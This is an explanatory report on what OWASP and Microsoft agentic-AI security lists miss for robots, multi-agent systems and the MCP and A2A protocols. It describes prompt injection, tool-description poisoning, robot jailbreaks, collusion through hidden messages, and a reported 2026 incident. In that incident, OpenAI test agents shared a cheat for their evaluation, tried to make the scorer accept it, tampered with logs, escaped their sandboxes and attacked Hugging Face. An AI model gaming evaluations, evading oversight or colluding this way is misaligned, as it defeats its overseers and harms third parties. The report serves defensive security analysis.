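The agentic Top 10 would not have helped much here, and it should not have to, because OWASP has had a separate Top 10 for connected devices since 2014. The 2018 edition ranks weak and built-in passwords first. But the agentic guide leaves that list out of its recommended companions, so a team that adds a language model to a robot could follow every reference in the guide without finding the most relevant list.

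### Danger without an attacker

A robot can hurt someone because its model does not recognise a danger. Google DeepMind's researchers test for this with the ASIMOV benchmark, which they introduced in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which bases its scenarios on injury reports from American hospitals. In one, a three-year-old has put one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, and the model has to identify the danger and judge whether a proposed action would reduce it.

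The benchmark has 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 images paired with a physical limit, such as the heaviest object the robot can lift. In September 2025, leading models did well at recognising dangers in text and much worse at the tasks closer to a robot's work:

- **Written dangers.** GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average.
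- **Effects of an action.** The best score for judging how an action would change the risk was about 74%.
- **Video.** GPT-5's accuracy fell by 40 points compared with text, and that of Claude Opus 4.1 by 27 points.
- **Physical limits.** Models pointed to an object that broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

Models also had to identify the last moment at which somebody could still have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a person walking at 1.6 metres per second to cover 1.2 metres. Smaller models generally did worse on the benchmark, but a robot may need a small, fast model on board to react in time.

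Real homes are probably harder than these tests. Jindal and colleagues removed ambiguous cases by discarding scenarios on which their human raters disagreed. Google's models generated the scenarios and videos, which might favour Gemini, although people supplied the correct answers. A multiple-choice test also doesn't measure whether a model that recognises a danger would avoid it when controlling a moving arm.

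Models have improved since then. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) released Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model for reasoning about physical tasks. According to *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, an article by the software vendor Labellerr, DeepMind's robotics models beat Gemini 3.0 Flash on tasks based on injury reports, by 6% in text and 10% in video. These figures only compare models, so they don't show how often the new one still misses a danger. Jindal and colleagues found that more reasoning time improved safety, but a robot cannot always wait.

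### How far the lists reach

OWASP's longer guide, which covers software systems, mentions smart-home devices only as examples of agent designs and has no attack scenario about them. Its one scenario with lethal force involves a military drone that "reportedly" treated an operator's command to abort as an obstacle to its mission. The scenario closely resembles a story that a US Air Force colonel told in 2023. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and the colonel later described it as a thought experiment, so the scenario is weak evidence for an entry about robots.

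Some entries still apply to robots if the reader reinterprets them. The table uses the earlier 0-to-2 scale, and its last column again includes the longer guide and the LLM Top 10.

| Risk | Nearest entry | List alone | With companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model switches off obstacle avoidance | ASI02 Tool Misuse | 2 | 2 |
| A printed sign steers a vehicle | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | 1 | 1 |
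| A backdoor makes an arm drop its load | LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | 0 | 1 |
| An image freezes a robot | T4 Resource Overload | 0 | 1 |
| A robot hands a child a hot drink | None | 0 | 0 |

The first risk scores well because restricting an agent's tools is just as effective on a robot. The sign scores 1 because ASI01 covers planted text, but a team still has to decide which signs its vehicle should obey. For the frozen robot, OWASP warns that overload is especially serious in real-time systems, but quotas and rate limits would not stop the attack in *FreezeVLA* because it doesn't overload anything.

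Microsoft mentions the subject only at the end of its June 2026 revision, where it lists "physical environment interaction" as one of three new capabilities that it expects to produce more failures. Microsoft is a little late in treating this as a future concern, since Robey and colleagues had jailbroken a commercial robot 20 months earlier. But it based the revision on its own tests of deployed agents, and a team that hasn't tested robots has good reason not to invent categories for them.

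### Do machinery law and robot standards cover the rest?

OWASP could reply that robot safety is another profession's job. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive. It requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to reduce them before sale. It also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, a requirement the directive did not spell out. An outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Cars and aircraft mostly fall under other laws.

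A new edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, came out in 2025. ISO/TS 15066, from 2016, sets power and force limits for robots that work beside people. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Jindal and colleagues consider both useful for testing AI-driven robots, but note that they were designed for traditional automation.

That origin matters because the usual method depends on predictable behaviour. An engineer starts with a defined task, lists the hazards of each movement and chooses fences, speed limits and emergency stops to match. This works well for a welding robot that repeats one program, but a household robot that accepts any spoken request does not have a defined task in the same sense. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the regulation requires the control system to stay within a "defined task and movement space". Software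 limits or a fence can easily enforce the movement space, but it is much less clear what the defined task of a general-purpose robot would be.

Even so, the older approach has a major advantage because a physical limit works without any prediction of what the model will do. If the motors cannot push hard enough to injure someone, it doesn't matter whether a jailbreak, a backdoor or a simple mistake caused the push. The limit has to be outside the model's control, unlike the Go2's obstacle avoidance. A model's own caution cannot replace it. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models designed to stop work when a person enters their area, but warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes combining the model's reasoning about safety with separate low-level systems for tasks such as avoiding collisions.

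Limits on speed and force don't address dangers that come from the meaning of an action. In Robey and colleagues' tests, the Jackal agreed to block an emergency exit. A robot blocking an exit stands still and presses on nobody, so it complies with every limit on movement and contact. A robot that gently hands a child a hot drink also complies. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* criticises current standards for a narrow focus on hardware, and on this point the criticism is fair. The rules on stopping also leave a partial gap. The regulation requires that an emergency stop create no additional risks, but this is difficult to achieve for a robot that has to balance. ISO has started work on a separate standard for such robots.

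The two professions therefore leave some risks uncovered, and a software company that connects a language model to a robot it has bought is the most likely to miss them. Its engineers would probably start with the agentic Top 10. Under the Machinery Regulation, however, a company can take on the legal duties of a manufacturer if it makes a change to a machine, even a purely digital one, that the maker did not plan and that creates a new hazard requiring new protective measures. Before connecting the model, the company should ask the robot's maker which uses the existing risk assessment covers, and have a machine-safety engineer assess any others.

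## Which risks of many agents acting together do the lists miss?

Many companies divide a job among several agents, and a group can fail in ways that assessing each agent separately would not reveal. The security lists cover groups of agents, but most of their entries start with an attacker or a faulty part, and some group failures start with neither.

### What the lists already name

OWASP's longer guide lists three threats specific to multi-agent systems. T12, Agent Communication Poisoning, covers attackers inserting false information into the messages that agents exchange. T13, Rogue Agents, covers a malicious or compromised agent inside the group. In one scenario, such an agent sends a fraudulent payment through several low-privilege agents, whose separate approvals let the payment avoid a manual check. T14 covers people exploiting the way agents delegate work. For example, an attacker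 passes a request back and forth between two agents until the system grants extra access, as if the request had already been checked.

The agentic Top 10 adds cascading failures (ASI08), which can start with a hallucinated decision, a poisoned memory or a corrupted tool response. *Cascading Failures*, a lesson from the security vendor Snyk, explains that the entry is defined more by how the fault spreads across connected agents than by where it starts.

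In inter-agent trust escalation, a compromised agent lies about its identity or permissions. Microsoft compares this to the "confused deputy" problem in ordinary software, where someone without privileges tricks a more privileged program into acting for them. The compromised agent does this with natural language instead of system calls.

Each of these failures starts with an attacker, a compromised agent or an error, which a team can look for. OWASP recommends first understanding the threats to individual agents, then assessing how those threats spread through the group. This is a sensible way to find small weaknesses that grow, but it can't find a failure in a group whose members have no weaknesses of their own.

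ASI10, Rogue Agents, covers a little more because, in Microsoft's summary, it includes agents that drift into harmful behaviour without an attacker. Snyk's *Rogue agents* warns that each of a rogue agent's actions can look reasonable and that the danger comes from the pattern. But Snyk also defines rogue agents as malicious or compromised, so a team that works from this entry will probably look for one bad agent.

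### A leak with no faulty part

In an emergent failure, several parts interact and cause harm even though each part works as specified. Suppose a company has two agents. The records agent can read staff and customer files and answer questions from inside the company, but it can't send anything outside. The mail agent can write to customers and suppliers but can't open any files. Neither agent can both read a private record and send it to an outsider, so the design looks careful.

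1. A supplier emails to ask why the company has not paid its invoice.
2. The mail agent asks the records agent for the reason.
3. The records agent finds that the manager who approves invoices is on leave after an operation, and reports this. Its check confirms that the question came from inside the company.
4. The mail agent apologises to the supplier and explains the delay. Its check confirms that the supplier is a known contact and that the email contains no passwords or card numbers.

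The supplier now knows about an employee's operation. Both agents told the truth and stayed within their permissions, and no outsider planted an instruction. A team that used the Top 10 to investigate the leak would look for a hijacked goal, a forged message or a rogue agent, and find none of them.

The number of possible leaks grows quickly with the number of agents. If five agents can read private data and four others can write to outsiders, 20 pairs could leak data, even though no single agent has both permissions. A human reviewer may miss these leaks because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, approval screens can show the tools each agent uses but not the whole chain when one agent's work triggers another's.

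Simulations suggest that agents often share more than they should. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) summarises two relevant tests. MAGPIE, the closer one to the example above, has 200 tasks that require agents to share some information and withhold the rest. Without any attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked up to 50.7% of the sensitive information, even when its instructions explicitly forbade it. GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1%. These are the worst results, not averages, and both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

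AgentLeak tested five language models in 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business. It found a leakage rate of 68.8% in the messages between agents. An audit of only the system's final output would have missed 41.7% of the violations. AgentLeak includes deliberate attacks, so its rates are weaker evidence about accidental leaks, but in either case a company that checks only the final output won't see private data spreading inside the system.

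### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by the agents' goals instead of by the attacker's method. Their report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025, describes three types:

- **Miscoordination.** The agents share a goal but fail to work together. For example, two maintenance agents find two copies of a file, and each deletes one because it expects the other copy to remain.
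- **Conflict.** The agents have different goals and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Purchasing agents from two hospitals might bid against each other for the same medicine until both have overspent.
- **Collusion.** The agents cooperate when people need them to compete or to check each other. A reviewing agent might approve a coding agent's faulty work in return for the same favour later.

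The report also describes seven risk factors, which are conditions that make such failures more likely or more harmful. The table compares all ten with OWASP's two agentic documents and Microsoft's taxonomy. "Partly named" means an entry covers only one aspect of the problem, or covers it only when an attacker or a compromised agent is involved.

| Failure or risk factor | Meaning | Nearest entry | Coverage |
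|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with a shared goal get in each other's way | T12, where an attacker creates disagreement | Partly named |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals harm each other or bystanders | None | Absent |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate against people's interests | ASI10 | Partly named |
| Information asymmetries | Each agent knows something that the others don't | T14, where a fraudster exploits separate identity checks | Partly named |
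| Network effects | The pattern of connections makes a small change spread widely | ASI08 | Named |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours agents with harmful habits | None | Absent |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other in a loop that runs out of control | ASI08, if a fault starts the loop | Partly named |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others can rely on | ASI07 and trust escalation, which concern identity | Partly named |
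| Emergent agency | The group gains goals or abilities that no member has | None | Absent |
| Multi-agent security | Groups create new openings for attackers | T12 to T14, ASI07 | Named |

These marks are judgements, and a more generous reader could rate several risk factors higher. The pattern is still fairly clear, because both risk factors marked as "named" fit the usual work of a security team. OWASP's guide describes a marketplace of buyer and seller agents as a common design, but none of the threats it lists concerns their competing goals.

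ASI08 only partly matches destabilising dynamics, because these can arise without a fault spreading from one agent to another. For example, one seller's program might always charge 1.27 times its rival's price, while the rival's program always charges 0.998 times the first seller's price. Each rule makes some sense alone, but together they raise both prices by about 27% per round, so the prices double roughly every three rounds. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen described two sellers' programs on Amazon that had pushed the price of a textbook about flies above $23 million in this way.

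### How an instruction spreads

The lists name the spread of harmful instructions more clearly. In OWASP's "infectious backdoor" scenario under T13, one compromised agent in a financial system puts malicious logic into its reasoning, and other agents adopt it when they read that agent's output. But the entry gives a team no way to judge whether an instruction would reach two agents or two thousand. Borrowing from the study of epidemics, a rough estimate is

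spread rate = number of agents that each agent messages × share of them that obey

If each compromised agent messages five others and 30% of them obey, the rate is 1.5 new compromised agents for each existing one. In a large group, one compromised agent would lead to about 58 newly compromised agents in the tenth round. If only 15% obey, the rate is 0.75 and the instruction dies out after reaching about four agents on average. A test of a single agent would show that it obeyed less often, but not that the instruction had stopped spreading through the group. Limiting each agent to three contacts would also bring the rate below 1, even if 30% still obeyed.

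The most dramatic experimental result comes from PsySafe, a 2024 benchmark that Li and colleagues describe in their survey. It gave one or more agents a harmful personality and measured whether the behaviour spread. All the agents used GPT-3.5, an old model from 2022. Under the strongest attack, the rate of dangerous behaviour reached 98% to 100%, even on safe tasks. Filters on the initial prompt mostly failed because the dangerous content arose later, in conversation between the agents.

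BAD-ACTS, from 2025, tested eight newer models in groups where one compromised agent tried to persuade the others to carry out harmful actions. The attack success rate ranged from 3% for Qwen3 in debates to 53% for Llama-3.1-8B. These rates are lower than PsySafe's, but the tasks and attacks were different, so the two studies can't show whether newer models resist better. Larger models were often more vulnerable than smaller ones, and warning the agents about an adversary barely helped.

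The way the group is organized also matters, and a central coordinator does not automatically perform a safety check. SafeAgents, another 2025 benchmark in the survey, compared single agents with groups under a central coordinator. In one set of attacks involving harmful code, 62.5% succeeded against a single agent and 83.7% succeeded against the coordinated group.

Groups have a further weakness if all their members use the same model. The Gradient Institute (2025) lists "monoculture collapse" among the failure modes of multi-agent systems. Suppose three agents vote on a decision and each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong 2.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if all three make the same errors, in which case the vote adds nothing. This weakens one of OWASP's remedies for T12, which is to require several agents to agree on critical decisions, because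 a malicious instruction that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others.

### Collusion without a message

Two pricing agents can collude without communicating. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs each of them $5, to 100 customers a day. If both charge $10, they split the customers and each earns $250 a day. If one cuts its price to $8, it wins all the customers and earns $300 that day. But if the other shop matches the price, each earns only $150 a day from then on.

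An agent that learns from experience may find that undercutting gains $50 once and then costs $100 every day. Both agents then have a reason to keep the price at $10, and customers pay more than they would if the shops competed. The controls for ASI07, such as encryption and authentication of messages, don't help here because the agents exchange no messages. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* includes collusion in its summary of ASI10, but neither agent in this example is rogue, since both are making money as the shops told them to.

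Experiments have concentrated on more deliberate forms of collusion. ColludeBench, from 2025, tests for agents that coordinate through messages hidden in ordinary text. According to Li and colleagues, it covers 600 runs in four kinds of task, including one in which two sellers set prices. When the agents colluded, consumer surplus (the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they paid) fell from 79.3 to zero, so the agents took the entire benefit. The benchmark's combined tests detected every case of collusion without a false alarm. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often agents collude on their own, or whether the same tests would detect methods the benchmark's designers didn't think of.

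Colosseum (2026) tested six leading models on cooperative tasks such as allocating hospital resources and scheduling meetings. Hidden coalitions gained an 18.5% advantage over the baseline. Monitoring the agents with a language model was not a sufficient safeguard. Reliable detection required measuring regret, or how much worse the result was than the best one available. A company that wants to detect collusion should therefore check outcomes such as prices and allocations as well as what its agents write.

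Collusion also makes ordinary crime more effective. In a 2025 test of 16 models on simulated social platforms, agents that colluded on financial fraud succeeded about twice as often as agents that didn't, and their conversion rate reached 60.2%.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability with an evaluation called ExploitGym. Each agent had its own sandbox, and OpenAI had not meant the agents to communicate. In other tests, OpenAI lets some agents delegate work to each other.

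OpenAI gave agents in all the sandboxes access to Artifactory, an internally hosted package manager, so that they could install software. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that agents were already using Artifactory to communicate with one another in May. They used it as a message board, and in early July they compromised the service and caused an outage.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation.

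The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees wrote with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026) reports in his summary of the findings, which has the same title, that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days researching together how to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

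The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents escaped their sandboxes by exploiting another flaw in Artifactory, one that nobody had known about. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that about 700 of the 1,200 agents took part in the attack, and that the 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents also reached other companies' systems, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal Labs.

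The agents were not typical commercial products. Underhill (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, writes that several models were running with reduced safeguards and that an unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes the reasoning of one agent that concluded another was acting maliciously and decided not to participate, though its refusal did not stop the others.

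The message board probably mattered a great deal, because it made one agent's discovery available to all. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular cheat. If 1,200 agents work in isolation, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds it, but on average only about one agent can use it. With a shared board, all 1,200 can soon use it. The cheat would seem to pose almost no danger in a test of one agent.

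The evidence is strong for the main week and weaker for what came before it. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, but Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the web version of the report, gives the scope as 26 June to 13 July. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. A comment on LessWrong criticised OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. Outsiders depend mainly on OpenAI's own account of how the message board began in May.

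### Which entries would have pointed to it?

Several entries describe part of the incident. The table shows what each would probably have led a team to check beforehand.

| Entry | Match with the incident | Likely check |
|---|---|---|
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | Agents used a package service as a message board | Which packages agents can install |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents exchanged messages, but genuine ones | Encryption and proof of the sender's identity |
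| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A cheat spread from agent to agent | Whether errors spread through approved channels |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Agents went far beyond their task | The behaviour of each agent |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | Agents did not need a false identity to use the board | Credentials and permissions |

ASI02 and ASI10 come closest. A thorough team could have started with ASI02 and asked what else an agent might do with Artifactory, including leaving files there for other agents. But none of these entries directly addresses the most important question, whether agents that are supposed to be isolated can communicate. ASI07 could even have misled a team, because its controls protect messages between agents, and better authentication would only have made the message board more reliable for the agents that used it.

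A team that thinks to ask this question can easily test it by having one agent write a file to every service it can reach, then checking whether an agent in another sandbox can read any of those files. This test would have exposed the channel, but not the unknown flaw that let the agents out.

The lists deserve some leniency in hindsight, because OWASP wrote them for companies that build applications, not for a laboratory that tests the hacking skills of unreleased models. OpenAI also didn't need a list to learn about the message board, because its own monitoring tool had found it ten days before the week that the investigators examined. A better checklist might have led OpenAI to close the channel in advance, but it would not necessarily have changed the decision to let the evaluation continue.

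The incident fits collusion better than emergent failure. The agents pooled their work against the interests of the people testing them, and the group achieved far more than most of its members could have alone. It isn't a pure emergent failure because some parts clearly weren't working as specified. The agents were cheating, and Artifactory had security flaws.

### What the benchmarks test

Teams have more material for testing group failures than they did a few years ago. A May 2026 survey by Li and colleagues covers 40 benchmarks that measure how safely agents behave. Nine are mainly about multi-agent risk, more than for any other category, so Li and colleagues rate coverage of this risk as "high".

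That rating reflects the number of benchmarks, not their depth. All nine run in sandboxes and give agents limited tools. Six measure only safety, so a group of agents that refused to do anything could score perfectly. Only two had passed peer review by early 2026. None of the nine tests how failures cascade between agents in production, or how those agents might start to coordinate over a long period.

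Researchers should not start a cascade in a working bank, but a realistic copy of a company's systems would be a reasonable substitute. None of the nine provides a live system or a realistic copy, which probably makes the published results too optimistic. Across the field, Li and colleagues found consistently higher rates of unsafe behaviour on more realistic benchmarks than on less realistic ones that test similar risks.

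The results also go out of date quickly, and the survey does little to update them. Li and colleagues tested twelve models on four benchmarks to see whether the rankings agreed, and found no evidence that they did. None of the four is about multi-agent risk. The Hugging Face incident is therefore better evidence about groups of 2026 models than most of the benchmarks, even though it was an accident in one company's laboratory and not a controlled experiment.

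### Do identity and permissions explain most of it?

A security engineer could object that most of these failures are familiar problems in a new setting. In the records example, the company let private data reach an agent that could write to outsiders. At OpenAI, sandboxes that were supposed to be separate could all write to the same service. Security engineers have dealt with both kinds of mistake for decades. If the objection is right, the lists don't need an entry for emergent failure, because their entries on identity and privileges already cover the causes.

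Microsoft's advice on trust escalation partly supports this view. Microsoft recommends that agents prove their identity cryptographically, that every message carry a claim the recipient can verify, and that a coordinating agent never grant extra permissions just because another agent claims a certain role. These standard security principles should stop many of the attacks in T12 to T14. But although trust escalation is a problem of identity, Microsoft warns that tests of the model alone won't reveal it and that teams need to test complete tasks across the whole system.

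The objection is strongest for leaks. A company could label private records and block any outgoing email based on them. The label would have to stay attached when an agent rewrites the information in its own words, so the safest rule is to label everything an agent writes after it has read a private record. That rule would have protected the manager's medical details, but it would also have stopped the mail agent from telling the supplier when to expect payment, if that answer came from the same file. A permission can control which agent sees a file, but somebody still has to decide which facts in it are suitable for a particular recipient, and the agents in MAGPIE often decided badly.

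Permissions help much less when every action is allowed. The pricing agents may set prices, the hospitals' agents may bid, and three agents that share the same mistake may vote, so verifying their identities would not prevent these failures. The failures depend on how agents respond to each other, and in the pricing and bidding examples the other agent belongs to a different organisation. Permissions therefore address many failures within one organisation but few between organisations.

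OWASP can defend leaving conflict and tacit collusion out of its Top 10, because an application team can't change a competitor's agent, and competition authorities are better placed to investigate a whole market. A team can still monitor its own agent. If a shop's margins and its rivals' prices both rise soon after it introduces a pricing agent, while its costs stay the same, the shop should find out why before a regulator investigates.

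## Why do changing agent protocols make risks hard to list in advance?

Agents from different organisations can work together only if they follow a common communication protocol, which sets the rules for exchanging messages. MCP, which connects agents to tools, reached its fifth version in July 2026, 20 months after its launch. A2A, which connects agents to each other, broke compatibility with older versions in March 2026. Each new version can fix listed flaws and introduce others that no list mentions. The kinds of mistake change much more slowly, so a list can still name those in advance.

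### What a protocol settles and what it leaves open

An agent protocol typically fixes the format of messages and how agents find each other, prove their identity and hand work to one another, but leaves much else to the people who build each agent. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, says that A2A provides no standard registry of agents and no agreed meaning for the skills they advertise, so a company has to build or buy its own directory. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts A2A's development, the protocol also does not describe what a remote agent does inside its own systems.

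Many protective measures are optional too. Specifications separate what a builder must do from what it should or may do. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) criticises A2A for listing critical security controls under "should" or "may". Two agents can therefore both comply with A2A and differ greatly in how well they resist an attack.

### Handing a task to another company's agent

An importer's agent might use A2A to ask a customs broker's agent to prepare a declaration. Lotfi and colleagues divide such an exchange into six stages, and the importer has to take something on trust at each one.

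| Stage | What happens | What the importer trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The importer's agent downloads the broker's Agent Card, a file with the agent's skills, address and login method | The broker's agent has the skills on the card |
| Authentication | The importer's agent logs in | It is enough for each agent to know its immediate caller, even if the broker passes the work on |
| Initiation | The importer's agent sends an invoice, perhaps with the identifier of an earlier conversation | Nobody else can use that identifier |
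| Execution | The broker's agent works out of sight and sends updates | It uses the invoice only for this task |
| Interruption | The broker's agent may pause to ask for information or permission | The request comes from an agent that needs it |
| Termination | The broker's agent returns a declaration or reports a failure | The declaration is real work, not an invention |

Since version 0.3, released in July 2025, a card can carry a digital signature. A valid signature links the card to a particular key and shows that nobody has altered the card since it was signed, but it is not evidence that the broker's agent can handle customs work. The card's text also goes into the importer's model, so a malicious card can contain a prompt injection.

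### Calling a tool

MCP connects a client in the agent's software to one or more servers that offer tools. The importer's agent might use one of these tools to look up a tariff rate.

1. The client asks each server for its tools and receives a name and a description of each. The importer trusts the descriptions to be honest.
2. The model reads the descriptions and picks a tool. The importer trusts that the name leads to the intended server.
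3. The client sends the request. Since July 2026, the tool's name also appears in a header, a label outside the main message, so that a gateway can approve or block the call without reading the rest. The importer trusts that the label matches the contents.
4. The server returns a result, which the model reads. The importer trusts it to contain data and not instructions.

In tool-description poisoning, a malicious server hides instructions in one of the tool descriptions from step 1. The model reads every description to choose a tool, so the instructions can affect the agent even if it never uses that tool. Microsoft reports that this became a practical method of attack in 2025. Checking descriptions at installation is not enough, because a server can change them later. Microsoft recommends locking the version of every outside tool definition, watching for changes and treating descriptions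 as carefully as code.

In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) tested the trust in step 2. They connected a client to two payment servers, one legitimate and one malicious, that offered tools with the same name. The table shows how often the client called the malicious server.

| How the client chose | Malicious calls |
|---|---|
| First in the list, legitimate server listed first | 0 of 100 |
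| First in the list, malicious server listed first | 100 of 100 |
| Best description, legitimate server more convincing | 0 of 100 |
| Best description, malicious server more convincing | 100 of 100 |
| Identical descriptions, random choice | 52 of 100 |

The experiment is useful because it shows that nothing in MCP prevented the wrong call. The percentages mean little, since the first four follow directly from the rule for choosing and the last comes from a 50/50 random choice between two servers. An attacker would still have to get a server connected to the client. A client can reduce the risk by checking which server offers each tool, but the protocol did not require a verified link between each tool and its server.

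### When did the lists catch up?

The table shows the main protocol releases beside the list entries that followed them. Most of the early dates come from Lotfi and colleagues, and the Agentic AI Foundation's guide describes the August 2025 merger.

| Date | Protocols | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP | |
| April 2025 | Google introduces A2A | Microsoft's first taxonomy, with no MCP category |
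| June 2025 | Google hands A2A to the Linux Foundation | |
| July 2025 | A2A 0.3 adds optional card signatures | |
| August 2025 | IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) merges into A2A | |
| November 2025 | MCP's fourth version | |
| December 2025 | Anthropic hands MCP to the Linux Foundation | OWASP's T16 and ASI07 |
| March 2026 | A2A 1.0 | |
| June 2026 | | Microsoft's category for MCP and plugin abuse |
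| July 2026 | MCP's fifth version | |

Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) describes A2A 1.0 as the first stable version. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts the July release of MCP as the fifth, and Granados's *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026) still called it the latest in September. According to Ghumare, a payment protocol from Google Cloud and PayPal also runs alongside A2A, and MCP now has extensions with their own version numbers.

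OWASP's T16, Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse, lists MCP and A2A as examples. It appeared 13 months after MCP and eight months after A2A, in the same month as OWASP's ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication. Microsoft's category came 19 months after MCP. MCP's five versions came out five months apart on average, so two or three could appear in the time it took either organisation to publish an entry.

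These delays are partly understandable, because few companies used MCP in its first months. Lotfi and colleagues date its adoption by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to early 2025. Microsoft's first taxonomy also included a broader category, compromised functions, that a careful reader could have applied to MCP tools. But by the time OWASP published T16, companies had been connecting agents through both protocols for months.

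Microsoft counts 99 CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) for MCP-related software in 2025, or about two a week. The count covers software built for MCP, so it does not mean that the protocol itself had 99 flaws. It also depends on how hard researchers looked, and it doesn't measure how many people used the affected software. A Top 10 list could not name 99 separate flaws, so a team that wants to know whether its own server has one needs to check the catalogue.

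### What a new version fixes and what it adds

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) shows why a list entry about a specific flaw can go out of date. In the previous version, a client opened a session, and the server issued an identifier that the client had to include in every later request. An attacker who stole the identifier could try to use the session. The new version removed sessions, so each request is now independent and any copy of the server can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

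Some servers still need to remember things between requests. The project suggests that the server give the model an identifier, such as a basket number, which the model passes back on later calls. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), this is more powerful than hidden session data because the model can reason about the identifier and use it across tools. But the server now has to check that each basket belongs to the caller, or one customer could open another customer's basket by supplying its number.

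The way a server asks for confirmation also changed. It used to hold a connection open while it waited. Now it sends the question with a record of the unfinished work, and the client returns the record with its answer. In the project's example, the question is whether to delete three files, and the record lists them in an encoding anyone can reverse. If a server checks the caller's permission for those files before asking, then accepts the returned record without checking it, a dishonest client could substitute other files. The server can prevent this by signing the record or repeating the permission check.

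Other changes close security gaps. Clients must now check which login server issued a response, which guards against attackers tricking them into confusing one server with another. They also must not reuse credentials from one login server at another.

A2A and MCP sometimes change in opposite directions. A2A 1.0 added a function that lists the tasks a client is allowed to see. Four months later, MCP's developers removed their task-listing function because they could not safely limit its results without sessions. A checklist item about task listing would have become relevant to A2A and then obsolete for the latest version of MCP.

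Small differences matter too. When a server needs more input, it marks its reply with a particular word, spelled "inputRequired" in the announcement of the release candidate and "input_required" in the final announcement. A security filter that looked only for the first spelling could miss the second. In *MCP 2026-07-28*, published a week before the release, Jaiswal (2026) told readers to check the candidate's details against the final specification.

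### Old and new versions together

Companies seldom upgrade everything at once. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* notes that different teams often maintain the agents in one system and release new versions on different schedules. The official A2A software packages are also updated at different times. According to Ghumare, the JavaScript package gained support for version 1.0 four months after the specification was ready. The packages can also use version 0.3, which keeps older agents working but may leave a company with two versions to secure.

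A protocol upgrade can disable a safeguard without any attacker. In A2A 0.3, a task in progress has the state "working", which version 1.0 renames "TASK_STATE_WORKING". A monitor that raises an alarm when too many tasks are "working" would count none after the upgrade, and the lack of alarms would look like normal operation.

To make MCP more stable, its developers have promised to keep deprecated features working for at least twelve months, and they expect builders to adopt future versions without rewriting the basic connection code. If they succeed, new versions will break fewer safeguards. But old features will also stay in use longer. Three features that the July version deprecated will work until at least July 2027, so a security list for MCP users has to cover them until then.

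### Four protocols compared

In February 2026, Anbiaee and colleagues compared MCP and A2A with two less established protocols. Agora lets agents agree on their own rules for a conversation, write them down in shared documents and reuse them with other agents. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) gives each agent a cryptographic identity that does not depend on a central registry, and also lets agents negotiate how they communicate.

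The researchers rated each protocol on twelve weaknesses, which they grouped by whether they arise during set-up, operation or updates. For each weakness they gave the likelihood and the impact a score from 1 to 3 and multiplied them:

risk = likelihood × impact

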